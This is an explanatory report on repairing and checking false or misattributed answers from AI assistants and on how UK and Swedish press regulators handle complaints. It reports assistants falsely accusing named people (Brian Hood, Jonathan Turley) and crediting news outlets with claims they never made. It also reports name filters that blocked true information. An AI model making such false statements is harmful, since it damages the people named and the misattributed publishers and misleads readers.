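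## How a wrong AI answer can be corrected, and how to check that it was

A developer that accepts a complaint has to decide where to fix the error. The false statement may come from a web page, the search, the model's training, or the way the model combined its material. Fixing one of these often misses errors that come from another. The table lists repairs from shallowest to deepest. The crawling times come from Google, and the other times are estimates based on the work involved.

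| Repair | Time needed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or refresh the web page | Days to months, until the next crawl | Every assistant that retrieves the page | None, but the page's owner has to act |
| Remove the page from the index | Hours if the developer does it, days to months if the publisher changes its settings | Answers that would have used the page | The publisher loses links and credit |
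| Block a question or a name | Hours to days | The phrases or names on the list | True answers disappear too |
| Add an instruction or a checked fact | Hours to days | Questions that the system matches to the fact | The instruction can affect other answers |
| Check claims against sources before display | Months to build, then immediate | Every answer with sources | Slower answers, and some true claims dropped |
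| Edit the model | Hours to days | Some answers the model gives from memory | Damage to other facts and abilities |
| Retrain the model | Months | Everything the model has learned | High cost, and possibly new errors |

### The web page and the index

If a page is wrong, its owner can correct it, and assistants that retrieve the new version will get the corrected text. But search engines work from stored copies, which take time to update. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) quotes Google's advice to website owners that crawling can take several days to several months. Anyone with a Google account can request a faster update through Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, though they may need to enter a word or two from the old search snippet. The tool only works if the page has changed.

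Often, the source of a wrong AI answer needs no correction. The BBC's article on Peter Sullivan, for example, was accurate. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) describes an AI Overview that declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. The account had no reason to correct a joke, so any correction had to come from Google.

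Correcting a page also doesn't fix answers that an assistant writes without searching. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) put the same questions to AI search engines repeatedly and found that only 42% of ChatGPT's runs returned a citation. It attributes this to ChatGPT's tendency to skip the search when a user asks for a definition.

Removing a page from the index is a less precise fix, but it does stop an assistant from linking to it. Publishers can withhold their pages from Gemini by blocking Google-Extended, a crawler setting. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* identified 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN and Reuters, that Gemini never cited, although Google's ordinary search and AI Overviews both retrieved them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended. The setting does not cover AI Overviews, for which Google announced a separate switch in June 2026, according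 to ChatAI's *Google Gives Publishers New Controls Over AI Overviews and AI Search Results* (2026).

Removal can backfire for a publisher whose complaint is misattribution. The publisher may lose genuine links, while the model can still name it as the source of material it didn't publish.

### Blocking a question or a name

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that AI Overviews gave "normal" ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so seriously ill people might think their results were healthy. Google switched off the overviews for particular questions, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Storyboard18 reported that an overview still appeared at first for "lft reference range", an abbreviated version of the same question. Some hours after the *Guardian* article, none of the variations tested produced an overview, though Google still offered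 to pass the question to AI Mode. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google had acted only on specific phrases, not on health searches generally. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Outsiders therefore have to test different wordings to find out which searches a block covers.

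OpenAI has blocked some people's names in ChatGPT. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery that he had actually exposed. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed within his 28-day deadline to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023 ChatGPT broke off whenever a user mentioned him. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that his case may have produced the first such filter. It lists four more blocked names, including Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal.

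The filter was fast and apparently complete within ChatGPT, but it did not cover OpenAI's API, through which other companies build on the same models. It also blocked accurate information, so a user who asked ChatGPT about Hood could no longer learn that he was a whistleblower. Filtering a name also affects other people who share it. When ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer" in late 2024, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. OpenAI fixed this, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names remained blocked without explanation. OpenAI has also argued in data protection disputes that it can block false personal details but not correct them.

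Filters of this kind do not change the model. In *Position*, a paper about what researchers mean by making a model "forget", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) class them as external controls on a system that still holds the information.

### Supplying the right fact and checking the sources

A developer can instead give the model the correct information when it answers, either through a standing instruction or through a store of checked facts outside the model, which the system consults when a relevant question arrives. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes MeLLo, a research system that keeps corrected facts outside the model and repeatedly prompts the model to bring its answer into line with them. The developer can add, edit or withdraw an entry in such a store without changing the model, and an auditor could read the entries.

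A stored correction only works if the system matches it to the question and the model then uses it. *FisherEdit* (2026) points out that retrieval may miss the correction or rank it too low, and that models sometimes answer from their training instead of the information the system has just supplied. Standing instructions can also affect the answer in unintended ways, as the EBU evaluators' own instruction probably did with Gemini.

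An AI system can check its citations without waiting for a complaint. It compares each claim with the page cited for it, and withholds or changes the citation if the two do not match. *VeriCite* (2025) does this with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and cites only evidence that has passed. When a citation fails, the method in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ranks the other retrieved passages by the words they share with the claim, proposes the best one, and checks that passage before moving the link. To prevent altered quotations, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes restricting the model's output so that a cited passage can only be a word-for-word copy of the source.

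Such a check should have caught the Merseyside error, because the linked BBC article contradicted the answer's order of events. It would not have caught the boxing error, because the satirical post did say that Paul had won. It also doesn't automatically cover publishers' names in the text. A system that compares a claim with the linked page must also be set up to compare an attribution such as "according to CBC News" with the link's owner. That test would be simple, and it would target Gemini's most common fault in the EBU study. The published experiments mostly concern research prototypes and scientific questions, so how much such checks would improve a news assistant is still a guess.

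### Editing and retraining the model

If the assistant gives the false statement from memory, a lasting correction requires changing the model. Model editing changes a small share of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The usual method finds the parameters that link a name to a fact and adjusts them to link the name to a different fact.

Early tests of model editing reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tried six methods on ordinary questions that a small open model had answered wrongly, and the edits worked 38.5% of the time on average. Much of the difference arose because researchers scoring the earlier tests had fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its output at the length of the right answer, which hid any later mistakes. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another,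 as a developer handling complaints would, success fell to about 10%. A newer method, *EtCon* (2025), works better over long series of edits, but averages 44 to 57 out of 100 on a score that combines whether edits succeed, whether they carry over to reworded questions, and whether they damage other knowledge. *KLOD* (2026) cites studies in which accumulated edits made models forget earlier corrections or weakened their general abilities.

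*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for people who are the subject of false stories. The researchers edited models with negative statements, such as that an actress's native language is *not* English, and then asked what her native language is. With Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, and one standard set of facts, the nine editing methods they tried produced the denied answer in 76–86% of cases. On the set with the lowest rates, the range was 34–56%. The edits had linked the name to the word without the "not". Many corrections are denials, such as that the police did not charge someone or that a minister did not resign, so an edit of this form could plant the allegation it was meant to remove.

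All these experiments used models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the failure rates may not carry over. The results are still a good reason to distrust a developer's unsupported statement that it has "updated the model".

Full retraining is too expensive for a single complaint. Developers regularly release new models, but a new one may happen to lack the error or may bring it back. Further training on the corrected fact costs less but can leave the model inconsistent. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which the updated model gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them.

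Machine unlearning is supposed to remove the influence of particular training documents. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for methods that leave a model roughly indistinguishable from one trained on everything except those documents. Many methods described as unlearning only stop the model from giving a certain answer to certain questions, and rephrasing the question, asking it in another language or training the model a little further often brings the answer back. Even unlearning that meets the strict standard is poorly suited to correcting misattribution. If a model has garbled an accurate article, deleting that article from its training data removes a source of correct information and may not remove the error.

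### Why the same question gets different answers

Asking the question again is not enough to check that any correction worked, because the answer can change even if nothing has been fixed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make it always choose the most probable token, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that outputs vary even then. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), this happens because servers process each prompt in a batch with other people's prompts. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then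 differ.

Searching adds more variation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited in repeated runs of one query, dividing the number cited in both of two runs by the number cited in either. The result was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity, where 1 would mean identical lists. By the same measure, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found an overlap of 0.66 between two AI Overviews on the same kind of device, and 0.55 between one on a phone and one on a desktop computer.

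*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) is the largest test of the answers themselves. In July 2026, it put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, repeating each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for 60,000 responses in total. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. ChatGPT's lists still differed somewhat when it had run the same search and cited the same sites. A question that calls for a list leaves more room for variation than one about when an investigation began, so we can't infer from the 32% how often a factual error appears in one answer but not in another.

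Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that assistants disagreed with each other. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. A publisher that has confirmed a correction in one assistant therefore still doesn't know whether the others are right.

### How many clean answers are enough

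Suppose that an assistant still gives the false statement in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The result is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, an error-free run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty.

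| Clean answers in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One answer without the false statement is very little evidence that the error has been corrected. Even after 50 such answers in a row, up to 58 of every 1,000 people who ask could still read the false statement, at 95% confidence. If one of the 50 answers contains it, that upper bound rises from 5.8% to about 9%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 answers, all without the false statement.

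The tester also needs to know how common the error was before the repair. If it appeared in 2% of answers, 50 answers in a row would be free of it 36% of the time even if the developer had done nothing.

The formula holds only if every answer is an independent draw with the same chance of error and the tester recognises every error. If a search engine stores an answer and serves it again, 50 requests may produce only one independent answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found some evidence against this. Exact repeats were rare in their data, and answers close together in time were no more alike than answers further apart. However, they collected each set of 50 within minutes and make no claim about longer periods.

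The chance of a wrong answer cannot be assumed to stay constant over weeks. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked citations for 90 days and measured how much of the variation in how often assistants cited different pages of a website carried over from one fortnight to another. After two weeks, 40% of the variation was still shared for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies may also change a model without changing its name. A test that finds no error therefore goes out of date, and a serious error warrants another test a few weeks later.

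Each bound applies only to the wording tested. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, changes as small as "what is" to "what's" reduced the agreement between the ranked source lists of two AI Overviews from 0.69 to 0.49. The liver-test block also missed an abbreviation at first. Questions with a false premise need particular attention, because a model that correctly answers "Did Hood go to prison?" may still accept the premise of "Why did Hood go to prison?". Testing ten wordings with 299 answers each requires 2,990 answers per assistant. This is feasible for a university or a large broadcaster, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 in four days through a commercial data service, but it would be difficult for a local newspaper.

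The developer could check a correction more easily, because it knows how people phrase the question. A random sample of 299 real questions, with no errors in the answers, would put the overall error rate below 1%. A wording that makes up half a per cent of the questions could still produce a wrong answer every time, so the sample should be combined with tests of the wordings most likely to cause trouble, including the complainant's own.

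### Telling the people who saw it

A repair that passes these tests still does not help people who have already read the false answer. Press rules on the prominence of corrections are meant to reach readers who saw the original. A developer might in principle do this better than a newspaper, since it may know exactly who received the false answer.

To list every stored answer that had used a given BBC article, a developer would need records that connect answers with sources. Strauss and colleagues propose that assistants log every search in a standard form, covering the query, the pages retrieved, their ranking and the final citations, with a fixed identifier for each page. The log is meant to let outsiders compare the pages assistants read with those they cite, but it would also let a developer find the affected answers. The logs they examined would not have been complete enough for this.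 About 7% of the links cited by OpenAI's models did not appear in the search record, although the company's internal records may be fuller than those it shares.

The list would only be a start, because most answers that used the article would probably have reported it correctly. Suppose 100,000 answers drew on the article and 5% of them contained the false claim. An automated checker that found 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones would trigger 4,500 justified notices and 1,900 mistaken ones. About three in ten recipients would be told about an error they had never seen. If the claim were about someone's private life, the mistaken notices would also spread it to new readers.

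Notifying users also puts their privacy at risk. To notify people months later, a developer has to keep conversations it might otherwise delete, keep them linked to accounts, and search them when an outsider asks. A notice about a question on illness or divorce could appear on a screen that a family shares. People who use an assistant without logging in, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did with all three, may leave no address for a notice.

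Some designs would intrude less on users' privacy. The developer could attach a note to the old answer, visible only when the user reopens that conversation. Or the app could download a list of corrections and compare it with the user's history on the device, so that the company never learns whose history matched. A public corrections page would need no personal data, but hardly anyone who had seen the error would come across it.

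Ars Technica's account of the Hood settlement mentions only a filter on future answers, not a notice to people who had already read the false claim. OpenAI could have posted a general notice without searching anyone's conversations, as could Apple after the false BBC alerts. These two cases do not show what other developers do.

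## Press regulators and ombudsmen: IPSO, Impress and the Swedish Media Ombudsman

When a newspaper won't correct an error, readers in many countries can complain to a press council or ombudsman outside the newspaper. These bodies decide, usually free of charge, whether the article broke a written code of conduct. The BBC had no such body to complain to when Apple offered only a label for its false alerts. Press councils are therefore an obvious model for requiring AI developers to correct errors, although critics in the UK argue that the UK's largest press regulator fails the public.

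The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) regulates most of the big UK newspapers and magazines. Impress, a much smaller regulator, has official recognition, which IPSO lacks. Both date from the years after the Leveson Inquiry of 2011 and 2012, which examined phone hacking and other press misconduct. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* belong to neither and handle complaints through their own arrangements, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Newspaper Press*.

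### A complaint to IPSO, step by step

Publishers that join IPSO agree by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which newspaper editors write. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO's standards policy officer, Steigenberger, explains that Clause 1, on accuracy, requires journalists to guard against errors and distortions before they publish, and that it also covers "misleading attribution". Journalists must also correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and offer a fair opportunity to reply where appropriate. On this reading, a false attribution could breach the clause even if the statement were true.

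Clause 1 covers both care before publication and correction afterwards. A newspaper that took care and then corrected its mistake quickly and visibly may not have broken the Code, so the speed and visibility of the correction alone can decide a dispute.

Anyone can complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact, according to IPSO's *Our complaints process*. If an article is about a particular person and someone else complains, IPSO considers that person's position before deciding whether to investigate. Under the other clauses, which cover matters such as privacy, harassment and discrimination, only the people directly affected or their representatives can complain. IPSO can make an exception for a group if the alleged breach is significant and there is a public interest. Complainants have four months from publication, or up to 12 months if the article is still on the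 publisher's website and IPSO can investigate fairly.

IPSO's staff first assess whether the article might have broken the Code. They always answer people who complain about coverage of themselves, normally within 15 days. Other complainants may not get a reply, and if they hear nothing for 21 days, IPSO has closed the case. They have 35 days from the assessment to ask the Complaints Committee to look at it again. Many complainants are told no more at this stage than someone who has pressed a feedback button in ChatGPT, although they know what the silence means and can challenge it.

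If a breach looks possible and the complainant has not yet approached the editor, IPSO passes the complaint to the editor and gives the two sides up to 28 days to settle it. An editor can offer more than IPSO can order, including an apology, the removal of an article or a follow-up story. The editor can also delete material from the newspaper's internal archive. This remedy is the closest to the repairs an AI developer would have to make, because it is meant to stop journalists from repeating the error.

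If they fail to settle, a complaints officer investigates by sending written questions to both sides, who normally have seven days to reply. The officer also tries to mediate if both sides want it. IPSO publishes a record of every complaint it resolves this way but does not rule on whether the newspaper broke the Code.

The remaining cases go to the Complaints Committee, which can consider only evidence that both sides have seen and gives reasons for every ruling. When it upholds a complaint, it can make the newspaper print a correction or an adjudication, which is a statement of the ruling against the newspaper. The complainant then has 14 days to ask for a review, but only on the ground that IPSO's process was flawed. A reviewer independent of IPSO can make the committee reconsider, but cannot rule on the article.

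Complainants who win through this process receive no compensation, and IPSO cannot order an apology. IPSO can open a standards investigation into serious and systemic failings and fine the publisher up to £1 million, but it has never done either.

### Where a correction must appear

IPSO decides what due prominence means in the cases it handles. It has quoted its former chief executive, Matt Tee, as saying the regulator could dictate a correction's words, "in the font size we decide and on the page we dictate".

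In print, a correction that IPSO orders usually goes on the same page as the original article or further forward, though a regular corrections column may also be acceptable. The Scottish newspaper *The Press and Journal* had no such column when it came before IPSO's committee. According to IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media*, IPSO would not accept a correction two or three pages behind the original error, and told the newspaper to publish it on page three or further forward and on its homepage. The newspaper then set up a signposted corrections column.

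Printing a correction in a newspaper's usual corrections column does not always satisfy IPSO. On 24 April 2015, *The Times* published an article headlined "Labour's £1,000 tax on families". It accepted that the headline and opening sentence were inaccurate, printed a correction in its usual column eight days later, and amended the article online. The complainant was happy with the wording of the correction but not its placement. IPSO upheld the complaint and made *The Times* print the correction again, with a reference to it on the front page, InPublishing reported.

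Online, a correction can appear under the headline, at the end of the article, on the homepage, on a corrections page or in a social media post. IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* lists these options without ranking them. The committee considers, among other things, how long the inaccurate version was available and when the publisher learned of the problem. According to IPSO, a correction to a publisher's social media post generally has to go on the same platform.

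The *Publication Guidelines* of Ireland's Press Ombudsman leave less to judgement. A publisher that loses a case over an online article must put the decision, or a headlined link to it, on its homepage or among its first eight stories for 24 hours. If a printed article is also available online, the online version must permanently carry a prominent link to the decision at the top.

Most of these rules rely on the same readers returning to a page, and AI assistants have no such page. IPSO's rule for social media would be the easiest to adapt, because it puts the correction on the service where people saw the error. For Apple's false alerts, that would have meant a notice on the iPhone.

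### What happened to 6,534 complaints

IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. It investigated 555 of them, upholding 53 and ruling against 62. Another 193 ended in a settlement, and complainants dropped 56. The other 191 duplicated a "lead" complaint, which IPSO picks to represent a group of complaints about the same issue.

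IPSO and its critics calculate very different success rates from these records. In the table, "resolved" means that the newspaper and the complainant settled. The figure of 6,284 counts the complaints that IPSO rejected or assessed during the year, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026).

| Measure for 2025 | Calculation | Result |
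|---|---|---|
| Upheld, out of all complaints rejected or assessed | 53 ÷ 6,284 | 0.8% |
| Upheld or resolved, out of the same total | 246 ÷ 6,284 | 3.9% |
| Upheld, out of all investigations | 53 ÷ 555 | 9.5% |
| Upheld, out of investigations without duplicates | 53 ÷ 364 | 15% |
| Upheld, out of complaints that reached a ruling | 53 ÷ 115 | 46% |
| Upheld or resolved, out of investigations without duplicates | 246 ÷ 364 | 68% |

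The critics quote the top row, and IPSO quotes the bottom row, which it describes as a "favourable outcome for complainants". IPSO's figure counts every settlement as a success, but Sparkes and Chivers (2026) argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, a post for the campaign group Hacked Off, that exhausted complainants often accept whatever token remedy the newspaper offers. The critics' figure can be misleadingly low because hundreds of people may complain about one article. For example, *The Spectator* drew 469 complaints about seven articles in 2025. If all seven had broken the Code and IPSO had upheld one lead complaint about each, its uphold rate for the magazine would have been only 1.5%.

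These percentages don't show whether IPSO rejected the right complaints. To find out, someone independent would have to read a sample of the rejected ones. Hacked Off says it has seen strong complaints rejected without an investigation, but the post gives no examples.

IPSO took an average of 81 days over complaints that raised a possible breach, and 12 days over the rest. Sparkes and Chivers say a complaint takes five to six months to reach a ruling. Both could be right, since the 81-day average probably includes complaints that the parties settled early. The post also reports that people abandoned almost a thousand complaints. Only 56 of the investigated complaints were abandoned, so most of those people must have given up before an investigation began. Even 81 days may be too long for an error in an AI answer, because the developer could have replaced the model by then.

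AI developers might also face far more complaints than IPSO, which averaged about 126 a week in 2025. The earlier estimate for AI assistants in the UK was 480 a week, assuming the lowest error rate and one complaint for every thousand wrong answers.

Automated complaints could push the number much higher. In May 2026, IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints in less than a fortnight about newspapers' coverage of Misan Harriman, the chair of London's Southbank Centre. That was almost four times its total for 2025. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that they came through a platform that writes complaint letters at the click of a button. IPSO found several differently worded complaints about the same coverage, apparently from the same person. Some people also objected that they had not known the platform would share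 their data with IPSO. IPSO asked the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, for guidance, and proceeded with Harriman's own complaints as usual.

Even a single complaint can take longer to handle when AI has drafted it. In *Use of AI by IPSO complainants*, Wong, an IPSO complaints officer, describes complaints that cite clauses the Code does not contain or powers IPSO does not have. A developer's complaints office would need rules for grouping duplicates from the start, and perhaps a limit on bulk submissions. IPSO's practice of choosing a lead complaint is a workable example, although Sparkes and Chivers object that the lead may not be the strongest and that the others may identify different breaches.

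### The dispute over independence, and Impress

The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) decides whether a UK press regulator is independent and effective enough for official approval. A Royal Charter, a formal document issued in the monarch's name, set up the panel after the Leveson Inquiry and lists the criteria. Neither the government nor the press controls the PRP. Regulators apply voluntarily, and every three years the panel reviews those it has approved. Impress is the only approved regulator, and it passed its latest review in 2025, according to the PRP's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

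IPSO has never applied for recognition. In its *Response to Press Recognition Panel's annual report*, it writes that it "does not intend to seek recognition". Many newspapers have long regarded the Charter as a step towards state control of the press. The PRP argues that the system instead keeps both politicians and the industry at a distance.

Besides the low uphold rate, the panel criticises IPSO as a "de facto trade body" and objects that complainants have to do too much of the work of proving harm. It is also worried about a recent rule change that allows IPSO to reject more complaints without giving written reasons. Without reasons, a complainant has little basis for requesting a review. The panel has an interest in this argument, since its approval system covers few major publishers while IPSO remains outside it, but the facts about IPSO's powers and rules are not in dispute.

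IPSO replies that it publishes all its committee's rulings, statistics on outcomes and the annual statements it receives from publishers. According to The Transparency Project, an external review by Sir Bill Jeffrey found that IPSO had "influenced the industry for the better" and followed Leveson's recommendations in most significant respects other than recognition.

The critics' strongest argument is about sanctions. In more than a decade, IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or imposed a fine, so publishers have little reason to fear either. IPSO does sometimes deal with wider problems informally. In 2025 it worked with *The Jewish Chronicle* after concerns about a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza, and was satisfied that the newspaper had acted swiftly to remove them and apologise. The informal approach may have been better in that case, but it depended on the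 newspaper's cooperation.

Impress, which counts more than 120 publishers and more than 200 publications, is far smaller than IPSO, whose membership Tee put at 2,500 publications. One reason is that publishers never had much incentive to join. A law passed in 2013 would have made many publishers outside an approved regulator pay both sides' legal costs when sued, even if they won. No government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

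A person with a legal claim against an Impress member can also use Impress's arbitration scheme, in which an independent arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. The scheme covers defamation, breach of confidence, misuse of private information, malicious falsehood and harassment, according to rules published by Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators. Ciarb appoints each arbitrator, so neither the publisher nor Impress chooses who decides the case. The scheme cannot block a story before publication. Ciarb's *IMPRESS Arbitration Scheme* describes it as the UK's only recognised low-cost arbitration service for the media, a claim that depends on the word "recognised" because IPSO also has an arbitration service.

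AI developers could set up their own complaints body, but it would face the same objections as IPSO if they paid for it, wrote its code of practice and could leave when they liked. One answer is the Charter's model, in which the industry runs the regulator and an outside panel checks it against published criteria. But the biggest companies can still stay out, as has happened in the UK.

### Sweden's Media Ombudsman

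Sweden's Media Ombudsman investigates each complaint about newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and their websites and social media. If the ombudsman thinks the publication deserves criticism, the case goes to a separate body, the Media Council, which decides whether to censure the publisher, as Medieombudsmannen's *The System of Media Ethics in Sweden* explains.

In Sweden, a censured publisher must publish a statement of the decision and pay an administrative fee. The complainant's redress is the published statement, with no damages. Medieombudsmannen's annual report, *Årsberättelse 2022* (2023), describes the ombudsman's office as part of the media industry's own system of self-regulation, not a court or public authority.

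Complainants to the Swedish Media Ombudsman have three months from publication, and the rules on who may complain are much narrower than IPSO's accuracy rule. The article must identify the complainant, for example by name or photograph, and contain offensive or otherwise damaging information about them and their personal affairs. A reader who spots an error about someone else cannot complain. On that wording, Merseyside Police could not complain either, nor could a broadcaster that wants credit for its work.

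The Swedish test is also broader in that it covers unjustified harm caused by publication, not only falsehood. If a Swedish newspaper had published a young victim's name, as ChatGPT did in its answer about a Norwegian criminal trial, the victim could have complained to the ombudsman even though the name was correct. Such a person could also complain under IPSO's rules, but under clauses other than accuracy.

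### Ombudsmen inside newsrooms

Some news organisations employ their own ombudsman, often called a public editor or readers' editor. *The New York Times* created the post of public editor in 2003, after discovering that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and plagiarised stories. The public editor took up readers' complaints, questioned journalists and published criticism in the newspaper, but could not make the editors print a correction. The newspaper abolished the post in 2017.

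An in-house ombudsman can ask colleagues embarrassing questions and publish their answers, or report that they refused to answer. This works only as long as the employer tolerates the criticism, because the employer can abolish the post. In the Swedish system, a publisher cannot abolish the ombudsman's post, and a censured publisher must publish the decision even if its editor disagrees.

An ombudsman inside an AI developer might be better placed than an outside regulator to question the engineers, inspect whatever records existed, and tell the publisher which page the assistant had used and what had gone wrong. The BBC received no such explanation publicly after Apple's software turned Luigi Mangione's outburst into a suicide attempt. An ombudsman would improve on the developers' existing feedback forms even without the power to order repairs. But the publisher would still depend on the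 company to fix the error, and would have no outside appeal if it refused.

### The right of reply

Some countries give people a legal right to reply in a newspaper that has written about them. France's press law of 1881 gives this right to anyone a newspaper names or identifies. In Germany, the states' press laws limit it to replies to factual claims, not opinions. UK newspapers have no equivalent legal duty. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida right-of-reply law in 1974, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, because it forced editors to print material against their will.

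In a correction, the publisher admits that it got something wrong, whereas a right of reply lets the subject give their own version, which the publisher can print while insisting that the original article was right. Because nobody has to decide which account is true, a right of reply is quicker than a ruling and useful when the facts are disputed. However, a false statement stays in place, readers have to choose between two accounts, and the subject's version may itself be wrong.

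The Editors' Code provides for a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, and newspapers sometimes settle complaints by printing a letter. Unlike a denial in the original article, a letter in a later issue cannot give the first readers the other side when they read the story. In September 2026, Tobitt (2026) reported in *IPSO complaint against Press Gazette upheld over alleged sex offence admission* that IPSO had ruled against her own magazine because it had published a serious allegation without a rebuttal.

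A publisher that an AI assistant wrongly credits with a claim could easily write a reply, since it knows what it reported, but deciding where to put the reply is harder. The developer could attach it to the original conversation, but the user might never look there again. The assistant could instead show it whenever someone asks a similar question, but then many people would learn of the false claim only by reading the denial. If the assistant kept making the claim, the publisher would be replying to the same error indefinitely. Where the assistant has plainly misquoted an article, comparing the two texts would settle the matter, and a correction would serve everyone better than a reply. A right of reply would be more useful when an answer accurately reports a disputed allegation but leaves out the subject's denial.

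### What press codes cover when a publisher uses AI

IPSO and Impress have both explained how their codes apply to publishers that use AI. According to Steigenberger, the Editors' Code covers all published content, whatever tools produced it, and responsibility "always rests with the publisher". A member newspaper that prints a false quotation from a chatbot is therefore responsible for it. The same would probably apply to an AI assistant that a member ran on its own website. IPSO has also consulted its members on how they are using AI (IPSO, 2025).

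Impress revised its Standards Code in 2023, partly in response to AI-generated misinformation, and added advice on checking facts and sources, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Impress's 2025 guidance, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence*, goes through the Code clause by clause. It covers attribution and plagiarism separately from accuracy, so a publisher whose work was used without credit would not have to show that the article also contained a factual error. Publishers must also consider the rights of journalists and photographers whose work AI systems use, according to *AI in newsrooms*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Wiggin.

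IPSO and Impress have no authority over OpenAI, Google or any other developer as such, because their power comes from contracts with their members. Neither claims in its guidance on AI that it can hear complaints about companies that haven't joined. Impress has commented on Google in a submission to the UK's competition regulator, without claiming jurisdiction itself. The Swedish Media Ombudsman deals with media organisations, and its published remit does not mention AI assistants.

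The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) has come closest to addressing the question. In November and December 2025 it consulted on draft guidance that covered, among other things, a recognised regulator's remit over AI-generated content. It received one response, from Impress, according to its *Decision on guidance on the Royal Charter*. Such guidance can clarify what a regulator may demand of its members, but because recognition is voluntary, it cannot extend the regulator's authority to a developer that has not joined.

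The UK government's 2026 Green Paper on the media consults on whether trusted news providers should get more prominence online in return for meeting standards on complaints and AI use. Those standards would again apply to news providers. In its *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026), the Press Recognition Panel notes that people now meet journalism in forms that include "AI-generated summaries". It argues that this makes weak accountability in the press more harmful, and asks for stricter oversight of newspapers. It does not propose that press regulators also judge the companies that produce the summaries.

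If a developer joined a national press regulator, someone would have to decide which of its answers the regulator covered. IPSO already has a rule for three large publishing groups with readers worldwide, Reach, News UK and Associated. It generally considers complaints about their online-only material only if the content concerns events in the UK or affects a UK national or resident. A similar rule could work for AI assistants, and it would depend on what the answer was about rather than where the user was.

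### When one publisher misquotes another

IPSO's published procedure allows anyone to complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact. It does not mention complaints by one publisher against another, but it contains no exception for publishers, so a newspaper misquoted by a rival should be able to complain, particularly since Clause 1 covers misleading attribution. The newspaper would have to show that the mistake was significant, and a missing link or a small change to a quotation might not be enough.

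A publisher can also be responsible for repeating someone else's mistake. In January 2025, *The Telegraph* claimed on its front page that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. IPSO found that the newspaper had miscalculated the figure. The *Daily Mail* had repeated the claim online, and IPSO upheld a complaint against it too. If the same principle applied to AI assistants, a developer could not answer a complaint simply by showing that the false statement came from a newspaper.

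The Swedish procedure would be of little use to a misquoted publisher, because it is for people who have suffered personal harm. In the UK, the BBC could probably complain to IPSO if a member newspaper used an AI tool to summarise a BBC report and the summary changed the meaning. It could not complain to IPSO about the same summary in ChatGPT or Gemini, because neither OpenAI nor Google is a member.

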